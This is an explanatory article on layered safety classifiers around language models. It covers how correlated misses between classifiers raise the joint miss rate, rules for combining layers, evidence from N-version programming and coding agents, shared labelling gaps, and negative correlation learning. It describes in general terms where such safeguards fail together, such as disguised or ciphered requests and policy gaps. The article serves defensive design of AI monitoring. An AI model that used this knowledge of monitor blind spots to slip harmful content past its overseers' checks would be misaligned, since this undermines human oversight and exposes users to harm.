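# Classifier diversity without splitting the training data

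## Layered safety classifiers and why each one is given all the labels

A safety classifier is a model that estimates whether text going into or coming out of an AI system is harmful. Developers train it on a labelled set, a collection of prompts, replies or whole conversations that people (or other models, working from a written policy) have marked harmful or harmless. Training adjusts the classifier until its output, a single number called the score, is usually high for the harmful examples and low for the harmless ones. Someone then chooses a threshold, and the classifier flags any text that scores above it.

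A classifier can miss a harmful input or output, or raise a false alarm by flagging a harmless one. Lowering the threshold for flagging reduces misses but increases false alarms. Because almost all traffic is harmless, even a low false alarm rate can interrupt many harmless conversations. Suppose a service handles a million conversations a day and a hundred of them are harmful. A classifier with a 5% miss rate and a 1% false alarm rate lets 5 harmful conversations through and interrupts about 10,000 harmless ones. In *Path to Astra* (2026), its account of the safeguards around GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI warns users that the extra checks can slow, pause or stop legitimate work, including defensive cybersecurity.

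Developers place classifiers at several points around a language model. One can read the user's prompt, another can read the model's reply, and in systems that act on the user's behalf, a third can read the model's calls to outside tools. ChatGPT agent, which browses the web and runs software for its user, launched with checks at all three points, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025). Some of these classifiers are guard models, which are separate language models trained to judge prompts or responses. Others are probes, small classifiers that read the guarded model's internal activations (the numbers it computes on the way to its next word) instead of text. When several classifiers guard one system, each is called a layer.

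Adding a safety classifier improves protection only if it catches some inputs that the others miss. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, observe that stacking safeguards is standard advice in the security literature on language models, but that no one in that literature had measured whether any two safeguards miss different inputs.

### Rules for combining layers

Under the any-flag rule, the system blocks an input if at least one layer flags it. A harmful input gets through only when every layer misses it, and the share of harmful inputs that get through is the joint miss rate. False alarms add up across layers, since one mistaken flag is enough to block a harmless request. A developer who uses this rule therefore wants the layers to miss different harmful inputs but wrongly flag the same harmless ones. For example, if two layers both wrongly flag chemistry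 homework, the system interrupts chemistry students, but if one of them wrongly flags crime fiction instead, it interrupts novelists as well.

Under the confirm rule, the system blocks a request only if a first layer flags it and a second layer agrees. A harmless request is blocked only if both layers wrongly flag it, so it helps if their false alarms fall on different requests. But a harmful request gets through if either layer misses it, so layers that miss different harmful requests let more through in total, whereas under the any-flag rule they let fewer through.

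A third option is to average the scores and apply one threshold. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) does this for escalated conversations at the AI company Anthropic, with a weight of 0.55 on a probe and 0.45 on a guard model. Suppose instead that the weights are equal and every threshold is zero. If one layer outputs −1 and the other +3, the average is +1 and the system blocks the text. If the second layer outputs only +0.5, the average is −0.25 and the system lets the text pass. The any-flag rule would block in both cases, and the confirm rule would block in neither. With these thresholds, averaging always falls between those two rules, because it blocks whenever both layers flag and never when neither does.

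Averaging the layers' scores helps when their errors cancel. If each of two layers gives the right score plus an error of variance σ², and the two errors have correlation r, the error of the average has variance σ²(1 + r)/2. That is half the original variance at r = 0 and no improvement at r = 1. The formula applies to both harmful and harmless inputs, so a developer who averages wants the errors to differ on both. Averaging can still miss a harmful input if one layer correctly flags it by a small margin and the other wrongly gives it a very low score.

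### The joint miss rate of two layers

Score each layer 1 on every harmful input that it misses and 0 on every one that it catches. The first layer's column of ones and zeros has mean p₁, its miss rate, and the second layer's has mean p₂. The error correlation φ is the ordinary correlation between the two columns: their covariance divided by the product of their standard deviations. For columns of this kind the covariance is the joint miss rate minus p₁p₂, and the standard deviation of a column with mean p is √(p(1−p)). Substituting and rearranging gives

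joint miss rate = p₁p₂ + φ√(p₁(1−p₁)p₂(1−p₂)).

The identity is exact for any two layers that judge the same inputs, and Alotaibi and Ahmed use it in this form for attacks that get past two defences. Its first term is the figure that people reach when they simply multiply the miss rates. The second term is what the multiplication leaves out. (φ has limits as a measure, notably when the two miss rates are unequal.)

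If two layers each miss 5% of harmful inputs, the first term is 0.05 × 0.05, or 0.25%, and the square root is 0.05 × 0.95, or 4.75%. Each increase of 0.1 in φ therefore adds nearly half a percentage point to the share of harmful inputs that both layers miss. That share is 0.25% at φ = 0, about 1.7% at φ = 0.3, and about 3.1% at φ = 0.6. A correlation of only 0.3 makes the pair miss almost seven times as many harmful inputs as independent layers would, and a correlation of 0.6 removes most of the benefit that a second, independent layer would provide.

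At φ = 0.6, the second layer still catches 38% of what the first one misses, compared with 95% if the two were independent. Alotaibi and Ahmed point out that a second defence lowers the residual risk whenever it blocks anything the first one admits.

The confirm rule's miss rate is p₁ + p₂ minus the joint miss rate. For two independent layers that each miss 5%, this is 9.75%, nearly double the rate of either layer alone. Positive correlation between the layers' misses lowers this rate. False alarm rates are calculated the same way but depend on a separate correlation, which a developer has to measure on harmless inputs and which may differ from φ. If each layer has a false alarm rate of 1% and the false alarms are independent, the any-flag rule has a false alarm rate of 1.99% and the confirm rule 0.01%.

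| Correlation of the errors in question | Any-flag: misses | Any-flag: false alarms | Confirm: misses | Confirm: false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25% | 1.99% | 9.75% | 0.01% |
| 0.3 | 1.7% | 1.7% | 8.3% | 0.3% |
| 0.6 | 3.1% | 1.4% | 6.9% | 0.6% |
| 1 | 5% | 1% | 5% | 1% |

The best any-flag system would combine the top row for misses with the bottom row for false alarms. But a training method that makes layers differ in their misses may well make them differ in their false alarms too, which raises the system's total false alarm rate. A developer who can tolerate only 1% false alarms in total has to tighten two independent layers to about 0.5% each, and each layer then misses more. A fair test of any diversity method therefore holds the whole system's false alarm rate fixed.

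Deployed systems mix the rules. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes safeguards in which several fast classifiers check whether a conversation touches biology and chemistry or cybersecurity. A flag from any one of them sends the conversation to a second tier, where the system blocks a response only if a slower reasoning model judges it high-risk. The first tier uses the any-flag rule, and the two tiers together use the confirm rule. This arrangement makes sense only if the first tier misses very little, because the second tier checks only what the first flags. For ChatGPT agent, OpenAI set the first tier's threshold to catch at least 95% of biology-related content, and measured 96.0%. The second tier's reasoning model caught 83.8% of the dangerous content in a deliberately hard test set. These figures come from different tests of different tasks, so multiplying them would not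 give the pair's catch rate. On any shared test, though, the pair can catch no more than its weaker tier.

The Astra card also says that OpenAI trains the model's own refusals on biological topics separately from the classifiers "to decorrelate our safeguards". Separate training may or may not achieve this, and the only way to find out is to measure the correlation on shared inputs.

### The case against splitting the labels

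An old way to make classifiers differ is to train them on different data. Hansen and Salamon proposed this for neural networks in 1990, according to *A Unified Theory of Diversity in Ensemble Learning* (2023). But a layer trained on half the labels is usually worse than one trained on all of them. In the experiments of *Linear Iterative Feature Embedding* (2021), smaller training subsets made the members of an ensemble (a set of models whose outputs are combined into one decision) more diverse but individually less accurate. For guard models that read both images and text, *SafeAtlas-VL* (2026) reports that average F1, a score that both misses and false alarms lower, rose with every larger share of the training data at all three model sizes, although the curves flattened between half and the full set. *GuardReasoner* (2025) also reports gains from more training data. Splitting also adds little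 diversity, because networks trained on identical data already disagree a good deal. In *Assessing Generalization via Disagreement* (2021), Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues trained pairs of image classifiers, some on disjoint halves of the data and some on the same data with a different random start or order of examples. In both cases the two networks disagreed about as often as either one erred, and the pairs with shared data disagreed only slightly less than the others.

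Those disagreement rates imply a value of φ. Two harmful-or-harmless classifiers disagree when exactly one of them is wrong, so the rate at which both are wrong equals the error rate minus half the disagreement rate. In the experiments of Jiang and colleagues, pairs trained on the same data typically disagreed at 77% to 100% of their error rate, and pairs trained on disjoint halves at 100% to 111%. For two layers that err 5% of the time, this would put φ between about 0.47 and 0.60 with shared labels and between about 0.42 and 0.47 with split ones. Even if splitting lowers φ from about 0.60 to about 0.42, the gain disappears once halving the data raises each layer's error rate from 5% to 6.9%.

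These results apply only roughly to guard models, because they come from image classifiers and measure overall error rates, while a safety developer cares about misses in particular. The pattern is also not guaranteed. Jiang and colleagues explain it by the good calibration of such ensembles, meaning that their stated probabilities match how often they are right, but Kirsch and Gal (2022) show in *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"* that this calibration can deteriorate as disagreement grows.

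However, some evidence suggests that classifiers can do well without all the labels. Experiments in *TWGuard* (2026) suggest that a guard model for a local linguistic setting could be trained on 1,000 examples instead of 16,000 with a manageable false alarm rate, and Cunningham and colleagues' probe gained nothing from more than about a quarter of their data. In *The More the Merrier?* (2024), ensembles trained on the whole dataset were on average only 0.0095 more accurate than ensembles trained on subsets. Ensembles of four did slightly better with subsets, and using subsets cut energy use by about 46%.

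Splitting also has a security use unrelated to φ. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) examines Deep Partition Aggregation, a defence in which each classifier trains on its own disjoint subset and the majority vote decides. An attacker who plants a corrupted training example can then influence only a bounded number of votes. A developer worried about label tampering might accept weaker layers in exchange for this protection. However, splitting gives only limited independence even when it doesn't weaken the classifiers. In the image-classifier figures, φ stays above 0.4.

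A developer can instead give every layer the whole labelled set and use other methods to make the layers differ. Negative correlation learning trains the layers together and penalises correlated errors, while other training penalties reward disagreement more directly. The layers can also start from different architectures or pretrained models, read different representations of the same conversation, or have different decision thresholds or training objectives. Simply retraining the same classifier with a new random seed, which needs no extra labels, would give a φ of roughly 0.5 if safety classifiers behave like those image networks. How much closer to 0 does each of the six methods above bring φ?

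## What it means for two classifiers to fail independently

Two layers fail independently when a miss by one doesn't change the other's chance of missing the same harmful input, in which case φ is 0. Layers with unrelated architectures, or layers that read different things, such as text and activations, can still miss the same inputs. Even layers that often disagree, with one flagging inputs that the other passes, may not be independent. Of design difference, disagreement and independence, only independence enters the formula for the joint miss rate.

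### Different designs and frequent disagreement

Two computer programs can differ in design and still fail on the same inputs, and researchers can compare both their code and their failures. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) had twelve language models solve 224 programming problems in five programming languages. Switching models did change the code: C++ solutions from different models had an average similarity of 0.55 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.76 for solutions from the same model. But programs from different models still failed the same tests far more often than chance would produce. Asking for unconventional solutions did little to change the code or the failures.

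The inference from different designs to different failures is nevertheless common in work on combining safeguards for language models, according to Alotaibi and Ahmed.

Disagreement also misleads because weak classifiers can disagree more often. Two layers that each miss 20% of harmful inputs, with a φ of 0.6, disagree on 12.8% of those inputs, while two fully independent layers that each miss 5% disagree on only 9.5%. A method that makes both layers worse can therefore raise disagreement along with the joint miss rate. Disagreement over all traffic is even less informative because almost all traffic is harmless, so most disagreements will be false alarms by one layer. Disagreement on harmful inputs is useful if the developer also knows both layers' miss rates, because the three numbers determine φ.

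### Measures of dependence

Every measure for a pair of layers summarises four shares of the harmful inputs: the share *a* that both layers miss, the share *b* that only the first misses, the share *c* that only the second misses, and the share *d* that both catch. The table applies the common measures to three imaginary pairs. Each layer misses 5% of harmful inputs in the independent pair and 20% in the correlated pair. In the nested pair, the first layer misses 2% and the second misses 10%, including everything the first misses.

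| Measure | Formula | Independent pair | Correlated pair | Nested pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Double fault | a | 0.25% | 13.6% | 2% |
| Disagreement | b + c | 9.5% | 12.8% | 8% |
| Q-statistic | (ad − bc)/(ad + bc) | 0 | 0.92 | 1 |
| Error consistency | (o − e)/(1 − e) | 0 | 0.60 | 0.31 |
| φ | (ad − bc)/√(p₁(1−p₁)p₂(1−p₂)) | 0 | 0.60 | 0.43 |
| φ/φmax | φ over its largest possible value | 0 | 0.60 | 1 |

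Double fault is another name for the joint miss rate, which depends on both how accurate the classifiers are and how dependent their misses are. Two layers that each miss 1% have a double-fault rate of at most 1%, even if they always miss the same inputs.

The Q-statistic and φ have the same numerator, which is 0 exactly when the misses are independent. Q can range from −1 to 1 whatever the miss rates, but it exaggerates dependence when misses are rare. It is 0.92 for the correlated pair in the table, and also for two layers that each miss 5% and have a φ of only 0.39. It also equals 1 whenever all of one layer's misses are among the other's.

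Vision researchers use error consistency to compare image classifiers with people. It is defined as (*o* − *e*)/(1 − *e*), where *o* is the rate at which both layers are right or both are wrong, and *e* = p₁p₂ + (1−p₁)(1−p₂) is the rate expected if they were independent. Error consistency equals φ when the two layers have equal miss rates and is closer to 0 than φ when the rates differ.

A simpler alternative is to divide the observed joint failure rate by the product of the two separate failure rates. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) proposes this coincident-failure ratio for cases where one model writes code and another checks it. A ratio of 1 indicates independence. The maximum ratio depends on how often the classifiers miss. It is 20 for two classifiers that each miss 5% and 1,000 for two that each miss 0.1%, so ratios from systems with different miss rates are hard to compare.

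None of these statistics predicts ensemble accuracy well, partly because most of them don't account for how accurate the members are. According to Alotaibi and Ahmed, Kuncheva and Whitaker showed in 2003 that diversity tracks ensemble accuracy only imperfectly. When Nogueira and colleagues combined five programs by majority vote, ensembles drawn from a single model achieved only 24% of the improvement that independent failures would have allowed, while ensembles that mixed models achieved 44%. Yet the single-model ensembles were more reliable, solving 94% of problems against 91%, probably because they contained more programs from the strongest models.

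Another reason is that pairwise measures don't determine what three or more layers do together. Imagine four equally common types of harmful input and two sets of three layers, with the layers in each set labelled A, B and C.

| Type of harmful input | Layers that miss it in the first set | Layers that miss it in the second set |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A, B and C | none |
| 2 | A | A and B |
| 3 | B | A and C |
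| 4 | C | B and C |

In both sets, each layer misses half of the harmful inputs and any two layers both miss a quarter of them, so every pairwise φ is 0. Under the any-flag rule, the first set misses 25% of harmful inputs and the second misses none. Under a majority vote, the first set misses 25% and the second misses 75%. The layers are equally accurate and equally "diverse" by any pairwise measure, and the better set depends on the rule for combining them.

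### How far φ can fall or rise

The joint miss rate cannot fall below 0. Setting it to 0 in the identity that links it to φ gives the lowest value that φ can take, as long as the two miss rates add up to no more than 100%:

φmin = −√(p₁p₂ / ((1−p₁)(1−p₂))).

If two layers have the same miss rate p, the lowest possible correlation φ between their misses is −p/(1−p), or about −0.053 when each misses 5%. At these miss rates, negative correlation improves only slightly on independence. Out of 10,000 harmful inputs, two independent layers both miss 25, so lowering φ from 0 to its minimum would catch at most 25 more. Lowering φ from 0.5 to 0 would catch about 238 more.

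φ can fall further below zero as the miss rates rise. Two layers that each miss 40% of some difficult class of inputs, such as carefully disguised requests, jointly miss 16% of it if they are independent. Their φ could in principle fall to −0.67, where they would jointly miss none. Negative correlation can therefore reduce joint misses more on hard inputs than on ordinary ones.

Negative correlation between two classifiers' misses is hard to detect. If two independent classifiers each miss 5% of harmful examples, a test set of 1,000 such examples will contain 2.5 joint misses on average, and none about 8% of the time. Finding no joint misses in such a test therefore doesn't show that the correlation is negative.

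At the other end, the joint miss rate cannot exceed the smaller of the two miss rates. If p₁ is the smaller, the largest possible value is

φmax = √(p₁(1−p₂) / (p₂(1−p₁))),

which equals 1 only when the two rates are the same. In the nested pair from the table, the second layer catches nothing that the first one misses, and yet φ is only 0.43. Alotaibi and Ahmed warn for this reason that φ is not comparable across pairs with different miss rates unless it is normalised.

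Dividing φ by φmax solves this problem. The ratio measures how much of the weaker layer's contribution under independence is lost when the layers' failures are dependent. Suppose the weaker layer misses 10% of harmful inputs. If the layers failed independently, it would catch 90% of what the stronger layer misses. A φ/φmax of 0.5 halves that to 45%, and a φ/φmax of 1 reduces it to zero. A developer still needs the miss rates themselves to calculate how many harmful inputs get past both layers.

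### Why separately trained layers still fail together

Training two classifiers separately, from different random seeds, doesn't guarantee that their misses will be independent. *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* (Eckhardt and Lee, 1985) explains why for computer programs, and the same argument applies to classifiers.

Take a training method, including its labelled set, and imagine running it many times with different seeds. Let θ(x) be the difficulty of a harmful input x, meaning the probability that a classifier from one such run misses it. The average of θ over all harmful inputs is the method's average miss rate, p. Two separate runs don't influence each other, so the probability that both classifiers miss a particular x is θ(x) times θ(x). Averaging over all harmful inputs gives the joint miss rate:

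E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ) = p² + Var(θ).

If both separately trained layers have miss rate p, the definition of variance gives a joint miss rate of p² + Var(θ). Variance is never negative, so the layers jointly miss at least p² of harmful inputs, and exactly p² only if every harmful input is equally difficult. Comparing p² + Var(θ) with the identity for the joint miss rate gives φ = Var(θ)/(p(1−p)).

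Suppose that 90% of harmful inputs are easy, with a difficulty of 1%, and the other 10% are hard, with a difficulty of 41%. The average miss rate is 5%, so multiplying the two layers' miss rates gives a joint miss rate of 0.25%. The actual joint miss rate is 0.9 × 0.01² + 0.1 × 0.41², or about 1.7%, which is nearly seven times higher, and φ is 0.30. This happens because 82% of the inputs that the first layer misses are hard, so the second layer misses 34% of the inputs that the first missed, instead of 5%.

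When difficulty averages p, its variance is at most p(1−p). The variance reaches this maximum when every classifier misses the same inputs and gets the rest right, so retraining would not change which inputs are missed. φ therefore measures how close a method comes to this extreme. For the image classifiers that Jiang and colleagues trained on shared data, φ was about 0.5, which means that difficulty had about half of its maximum variance.

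Differences in difficulty also seem to matter for safeguards around language models. Alotaibi and Ahmed attacked seven safeguards and measured how strongly the harmful requests that got past one correlated with those that got past another. For pairs of safeguards that did not include a guard model, 71% of the association disappeared when they accounted for how hard it was to elicit each behaviour from the undefended model. The share was about half as large on a more strongly aligned model, so difficulty may explain much less of the correlation in other systems.

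### Combining two different training methods

Eckhardt and Lee's result assumes that both layers come from the same method. Littlewood and Miller (1989) extended the analysis to versions that developers deliberately produce in different ways. If method A gives difficulty θ_A(x) and method B gives θ_B(x), two separately trained layers both miss x with probability θ_A(x)θ_B(x), and the joint miss rate is

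E[θ_Aθ_B] = p_A p_B + Cov(θ_A, θ_B).

With different methods, a covariance replaces the variance. Because a covariance can be negative, the classifiers can in theory fail together less often than they would if they failed independently. Littlewood shows the same for redundant systems more generally in *The impact of diversity upon common mode failures*.

In the previous example, both layers used the same method, and the same 10% of harmful inputs was hard for both. Suppose instead that one tenth of the inputs is hard for method A and a different tenth is hard for method B. Each layer still misses 5%, but the joint miss rate falls from 1.7% to 0.09%, compared with 0.25% under independence, and φ is about −0.03. Nearly all of this improvement comes from removing the positive correlation.

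Whether the covariance is negative depends on what makes inputs hard. Ghanem points out that it cannot be negative if the same difficulty affects both methods, so that inputs that are harder for A are never easier for B. For example, a request in an obscure cipher may be harder than a plain one for every kind of classifier. Under this condition, if two harmful inputs x and y are drawn at random, the product (θ_A(x) − θ_A(y))(θ_B(x) − θ_B(y)) is never negative, and its average is twice the covariance. The two methods can do better than independence only if some inputs are hard for A and easy for B, and others are hard for B and easy for A.

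Mixing methods has a more modest guarantee that holds for any covariance. Since (θ_A − θ_B)² is never negative, θ_Aθ_B is at most the average of θ_A² and θ_B². The expected joint miss rate of a mixed pair is therefore no higher than the average of the rates for an A pair and a B pair. If the two methods produce equally good pairs, mixing them cannot hurt on average under the any-flag rule. But if method B is much weaker, two layers from method A may still do better than a mixed pair.

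The combination rule also affects how to allocate different methods. Littlewood and Miller derived an optimal allocation for certain systems that work as long as one component works, just as the any-flag rule catches an input as long as one classifier flags it. For systems that need two out of three components to work, they found no simple rule that avoids assumptions nobody can verify in practice.

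### The Knight and Leveson experiment

The best-known test of independence comes from N-version programming, in which several teams write the same program separately and a majority vote decides the output. Its reliability calculations assumed that separately written programs fail independently. Knight and Leveson tested this assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986).

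Nine students at the University of Virginia and eighteen at the University of California, Irvine, each wrote a program from the same specification, under instructions not to discuss it with one another. The program had to decide from simulated radar data whether to launch a missile interceptor. Each version first had to pass its own set of 200 random test cases, so that the screening would not filter out the same faults from every version. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 versions on a million random cases and compared their outputs with those of a carefully checked reference program. A version failed a case if it crashed or if any of its 241 outputs differed from the reference.

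The programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and the worst failed on just under 1% of cases. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 cases, and the published test statistic implies that there would have been about 126 such cases if failures were independent. In two cases, eight programs failed at once.

The students' shared schooling did not explain this, since the common faults that Knight and Leveson first analysed all involved versions from both universities. One version from Irvine failed on 936 cases, including all 323 on which a version from Virginia failed. For that pair, φ is about 0.59 and φ/φmax is 1. Several of the common mistakes were in geometry. For instance, more than one programmer checked whether three points lay on a straight line by testing for an angle of zero and forgot that the angle could also be 180 degrees.

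The result provoked a long dispute. Most of the criticism came from Algirdas Avizienis, a leading advocate of N-version programming, and his former students. Knight and Leveson, who ran the original experiment, quote them in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* as arguing that the problem was too small, that 200 acceptance tests were too few, and that a more disciplined development process would have removed most of the faults. The critics also cited their own six-version study, which found very few identical faults.

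Knight and Leveson reply that the versions failed on average only 0.07% of the time, which is hard to reconcile with careless development, and that the critics' published papers contain no test of independence. They also argue that counting identical faults measures the wrong thing. Many of the faults that made versions fail on the same input looked unrelated and were in different parts of the programs. Two safety classifiers could likewise miss the same prompt, one because of its slang and the other because of its length, and a developer who compared only the reasons would conclude that they were diverse. Knight and Leveson add that a later NASA study of 20 versions, whose team included one of the critics, also rejected independence.

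Both sides had some evidence, because redundancy can be useful even when versions don't fail independently. According to the reply, three-version systems in the original experiment failed on average 0.004% of the time, about one seventeenth as often as single versions. Knight and Leveson concluded that, for this one problem, calculations based on independence overstated the value of redundancy, not that redundancy was worthless.

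### Programs written by language models

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI systems instead of students. They combined five coding tools, 23 language models and three programming languages into 69 configurations, gave each the original specification, and kept the 48 programs that passed the 200-case screening. Across a million cases, two or more programs failed on the same case 429 times, compared with about 115 expected if they had failed independently.

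This is 3.7 times the overlap that independence predicts, compared with about ten times in 1986. The lower ratio doesn't show that the models failed more independently than the students, because one very bad program failed 10,469 times and accounts for most of the predicted overlap. Among programs written in the same language, the ratio ranged from 17.5 to 155.

In 158 pairs, the programs came from different coding tools and both failed at least once. Of these pairs, 87 had a φ of exactly 1, meaning that both programs failed on the same inputs, and 50 had a φ of zero or below. Of the 52 pairs from the same tool in which both programs failed at least once, 34 had a φ of 1 and only 6 were at or below zero. Changing the tool helped somewhat, but whether the two programs shared a particular mistake mattered more. Many had computed the circle that passes through three points when the specification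 required the smallest circle that contains them. An average φ would hide this pattern, so a developer choosing layers would do better to look at each pair.

Majority voting reduced the average number of failures from 387 for single programs to 131 for groups of three. Ron and colleagues take this as strong evidence that combining programs is useful in practice. However, one bad program accounts for more than half of the single-program failures, and two better programs can easily outvote it. Without it, single programs average about 173 failures, so voting did much less against the mistakes that many programs shared.

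The larger study by Nogueira and colleagues suggests that the result is not limited to missile interceptors, although it used mostly small or older models. They scored each pair of programs by how many standard deviations its shared failures lay above the number expected under independence. This score equals φ times the square root of one less than the number of tests. The average score was 2.04, which corresponds to a φ of about 0.7 if all ten ordinary tests for each problem count. The same conversion gives a φ of about 0.27 for the least correlated pair of models and about 0.8 for the most correlated pair, which were two weak models. Shared failures were more pronounced on edge cases, with an average score of 3.39, but part of that rise comes from having about twice as many edge-case tests. φ rose from roughly 0.7 to slightly below 0.8.

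These figures don't transfer directly to safety classifiers. A single bug can make a program fail several related tests at once, which raises φ, and this effect has no exact counterpart in a varied set of harmful prompts. Programmers also work from a precise specification, whereas a safety classifier learns from examples that people labelled under a policy with many borderline cases.

### The floor set by shared labels

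Training every layer on the whole labelled set gives each layer more data, but it also teaches them all the same mistakes. Some are label errors, where an annotator misapplied the policy. Others are policy gaps, where annotators correctly follow a policy that fails to cover some kind of harm. If every example of a new fraud method is labelled "harmless", a layer that learns its task well will pass that fraud. In Eckhardt and Lee's terms, these inputs have a difficulty close to 1 for every training method that uses the labels.

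Scattered labeling mistakes may matter less than systematic ones, because many correct labels on similar examples can outweigh a single wrong one. Systematic mistakes set a minimum for the joint miss rate. If every layer learns to pass the same harmful inputs, and these make up a share g of all harmful inputs, the system misses at least g under any of the combination rules, however different the layers are otherwise.

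Suppose two layers each miss 5% of harmful inputs, with 2 percentage points of this coming from a shared labelling gap. Outside the gap, the layers miss the remaining 3 points independently. The joint miss rate is

0.02 + 0.03²/0.98 ≈ 2.1%,

where the division by 0.98 is needed because the other misses can occur only among the inputs outside the gap. This is more than eight times the rate for fully independent layers, and it corresponds to a φ of about 0.39. Even if the layers never missed the same input outside the gap, φ would fall only to 0.37.

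| Misses from the shared gap, out of 5% | Joint miss rate if the rest are independent | φ if the rest are independent | Lowest possible φ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 points | 0.25% | 0 | −0.05 |
| 0.5 points | 0.70% | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| 1 point | 1.2% | 0.19 | 0.16 |
| 2 points | 2.1% | 0.39 | 0.37 |
| 3 points | 3.0% | 0.59 | 0.58 |

Adding more layers barely helps. With a gap of 2 points, a third layer of the same quality lowers the joint miss rate from about 2.09% to 2.003%, whereas without the gap it would lower the rate from 0.25% to about 0.01%. A developer then gains more from correcting the labels than from adding more diversity. A layer can get below the floor only if it uses information that the labels lack, such as what its underlying language model learned about fraud before being trained on the labelled set.

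Knight and Leveson did not think their specification had caused any of the common faults they found, because an earlier experiment had exposed its ambiguities. Forty years later, Ron and colleagues used the same specification and traced some failures to an ambiguous passage about comparing angles. If a specification for geometric calculations can stay ambiguous after that much use, a policy on what counts as harmful is likely to contain larger gaps.

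Label errors also distort measurements of φ. If the test set has the same policy gap as the training set, the affected inputs are labeled "harmless" there too, so the layers' failures to flag them don't count as misses and the measured φ is too low. In the example above, a developer using such a test set would measure a φ of 0 and a joint miss rate of about 0.1%, while the true rate was 2.1%.

The opposite error occurs when the test set labels harmless inputs as harmful. Good layers all pass these inputs, so they are counted as shared misses and the measured φ is too high. If 2% of the test examples labeled harmful were harmless, two independent layers could appear to have a φ of 0.39.

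A developer can correct the second kind of distortion with little work by having people review every joint miss. In a test set with 10,000 harmful examples, the layers in the example would all miss about 209. To find harmful inputs mislabeled as harmless, reviewers have to check the examples that are labeled harmless and that every layer passes. Agreement between annotators doesn't rule out these errors, because two people who follow the same incomplete policy will choose the same wrong label. The reviewers need to judge the examples by the harm that the system is supposed to prevent.

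## Negative correlation learning

Negative correlation learning trains several networks at the same time on the same labelled data. Liu and Yao introduced it in 1999 for small neural networks that predict numbers. Each network's training loss has one term for its own error and a second that pushes its output away from the group's average. If one network scores an input too low, another may then score it too high, and the two errors partly cancel.

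To apply the method to safety classifiers, a developer would treat the layers as members of an ensemble and train them to output 1 for harmful text and 0 for harmless text. The main experiments are on other tasks: regression (predicting a number), image classification and language modelling.

### The training rule

Let f₁, …, f_M be the members' outputs on one input, F their average and y the correct output. Reeve and Brown (2018), in *Diversity and degrees of freedom in regression ensembles*, restate Liu and Yao's rule. Each training step moves member m's output in the direction opposite to

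(f_m − y) − λ(f_m − F),

and moves it further when this quantity is larger. The first difference is the member's own error, and correcting it brings the output closer to y. The second is the member's distance from the average, and because of the minus sign the step increases that distance. The weight λ, usually between 0 and 1, sets the strength of the push.

The same expression equals (1 − λ)(f_m − y) + λ(F − y), a mixture of the member's own error and the group's error. The members have no effect on one another at λ = 0, while at λ = 1 every member receives the same signal, F − y, even if its own output is already right.

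The name comes from how Liu and Yao wrote the penalty for member m, as its deviation from the average multiplied by the sum of the other members' deviations. Because deviations from an average add up to zero, the other members' deviations sum to −(f_m − F), so the penalty equals −(f_m − F)² and is never positive. Two layers that score a harmful text 0.1 and 0.3 deviate from their average in opposite directions, but both miss it. The "negative correlation" in the name therefore refers to deviations from the average, not to a negative φ, which concerns misses and cannot fall far below 0 when misses are rare.

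### The ambiguity identity

The penalty has a mathematical justification that Krogh and Vedelsby published in the mid-1990s. Write a member's error as the sum of two parts, f_m − y = (f_m − F) + (F − y). Square both sides and average over the members. The cross term contains the average of f_m − F, which is zero, so it disappears and leaves

ensemble error = average member error − ambiguity.

Here the ensemble error is (F − y)², the average member error is the mean of (f_m − y)², and the ambiguity is the mean of (f_m − F)². The identity holds for every input. Since ambiguity is never negative, the ensemble error is at most the average member error, and the improvement equals the spread of the members' outputs around F.

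Liu and Yao's rule is equivalent to ordinary gradient descent on a loss built from these quantities, and the identity allows three ways of writing it:

loss = average member error − λ × ambiguity

= (1 − λ) × average member error + λ × ensemble error

= ensemble error + (1 − λ) × ambiguity.

The first line is the usual definition. The second shows that λ = 0 trains each member separately and λ = 1 trains the average as if it were one large model. The third shows that, despite the method's name, disagreement still increases the loss for any λ below 1. The penalty only makes this increase smaller than it is in separate training.

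Take a harmful text, so that y = 1, and two layers that each flag scores above 0.5.

| Outputs | Average | Ensemble error | Average member error | Ambiguity | Layers that flag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 and 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.01 | both |
| 0.4 and 1.0 | 0.7 | 0.09 | 0.18 | 0.09 | one |

Ambiguity is nine times higher in the lower row, but the ensemble error is unchanged because the members' average error rose by the same amount. Only one of the two layers still raises a flag. With λ = 0.5, the loss is 0.095 for the outputs 0.6 and 0.8 and 0.135 for the outputs 0.4 and 1.0, so training still favours the pair that agrees. At λ = 1, the loss is 0.09 for both, and training does not distinguish a pair in which both layers flag from a pair in which one misses.

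This also shows when the method can be expected to produce different members. Suppose a single member could produce the average output F on all the training data. Replacing every member with that one would keep the ensemble error the same and reduce the ambiguity to zero, which lowers the loss whenever λ is below 1. The best solution is then a set of identical members. This applies to linear probes that read the same activations, since the average of several linear scores is another linear score. Negative correlation learning on such probes, with averaged scores, would return the same probe several times if fully optimised. The method can favour real differences only when no single member can produce the ensemble's average output.

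### The upper limit on λ

Raising λ reduces the penalty for disagreement, and setting it above 1 turns the penalty into a reward. Consider two members that output F + c and F − c. Their ambiguity is c², so their loss is (F − y)² + (1 − λ)c². With λ below 1, the offset c adds to the loss. At λ = 1, it has no effect. Above 1, the loss falls without limit as c grows, so training can keep reducing it by driving the two outputs apart without improving their average.

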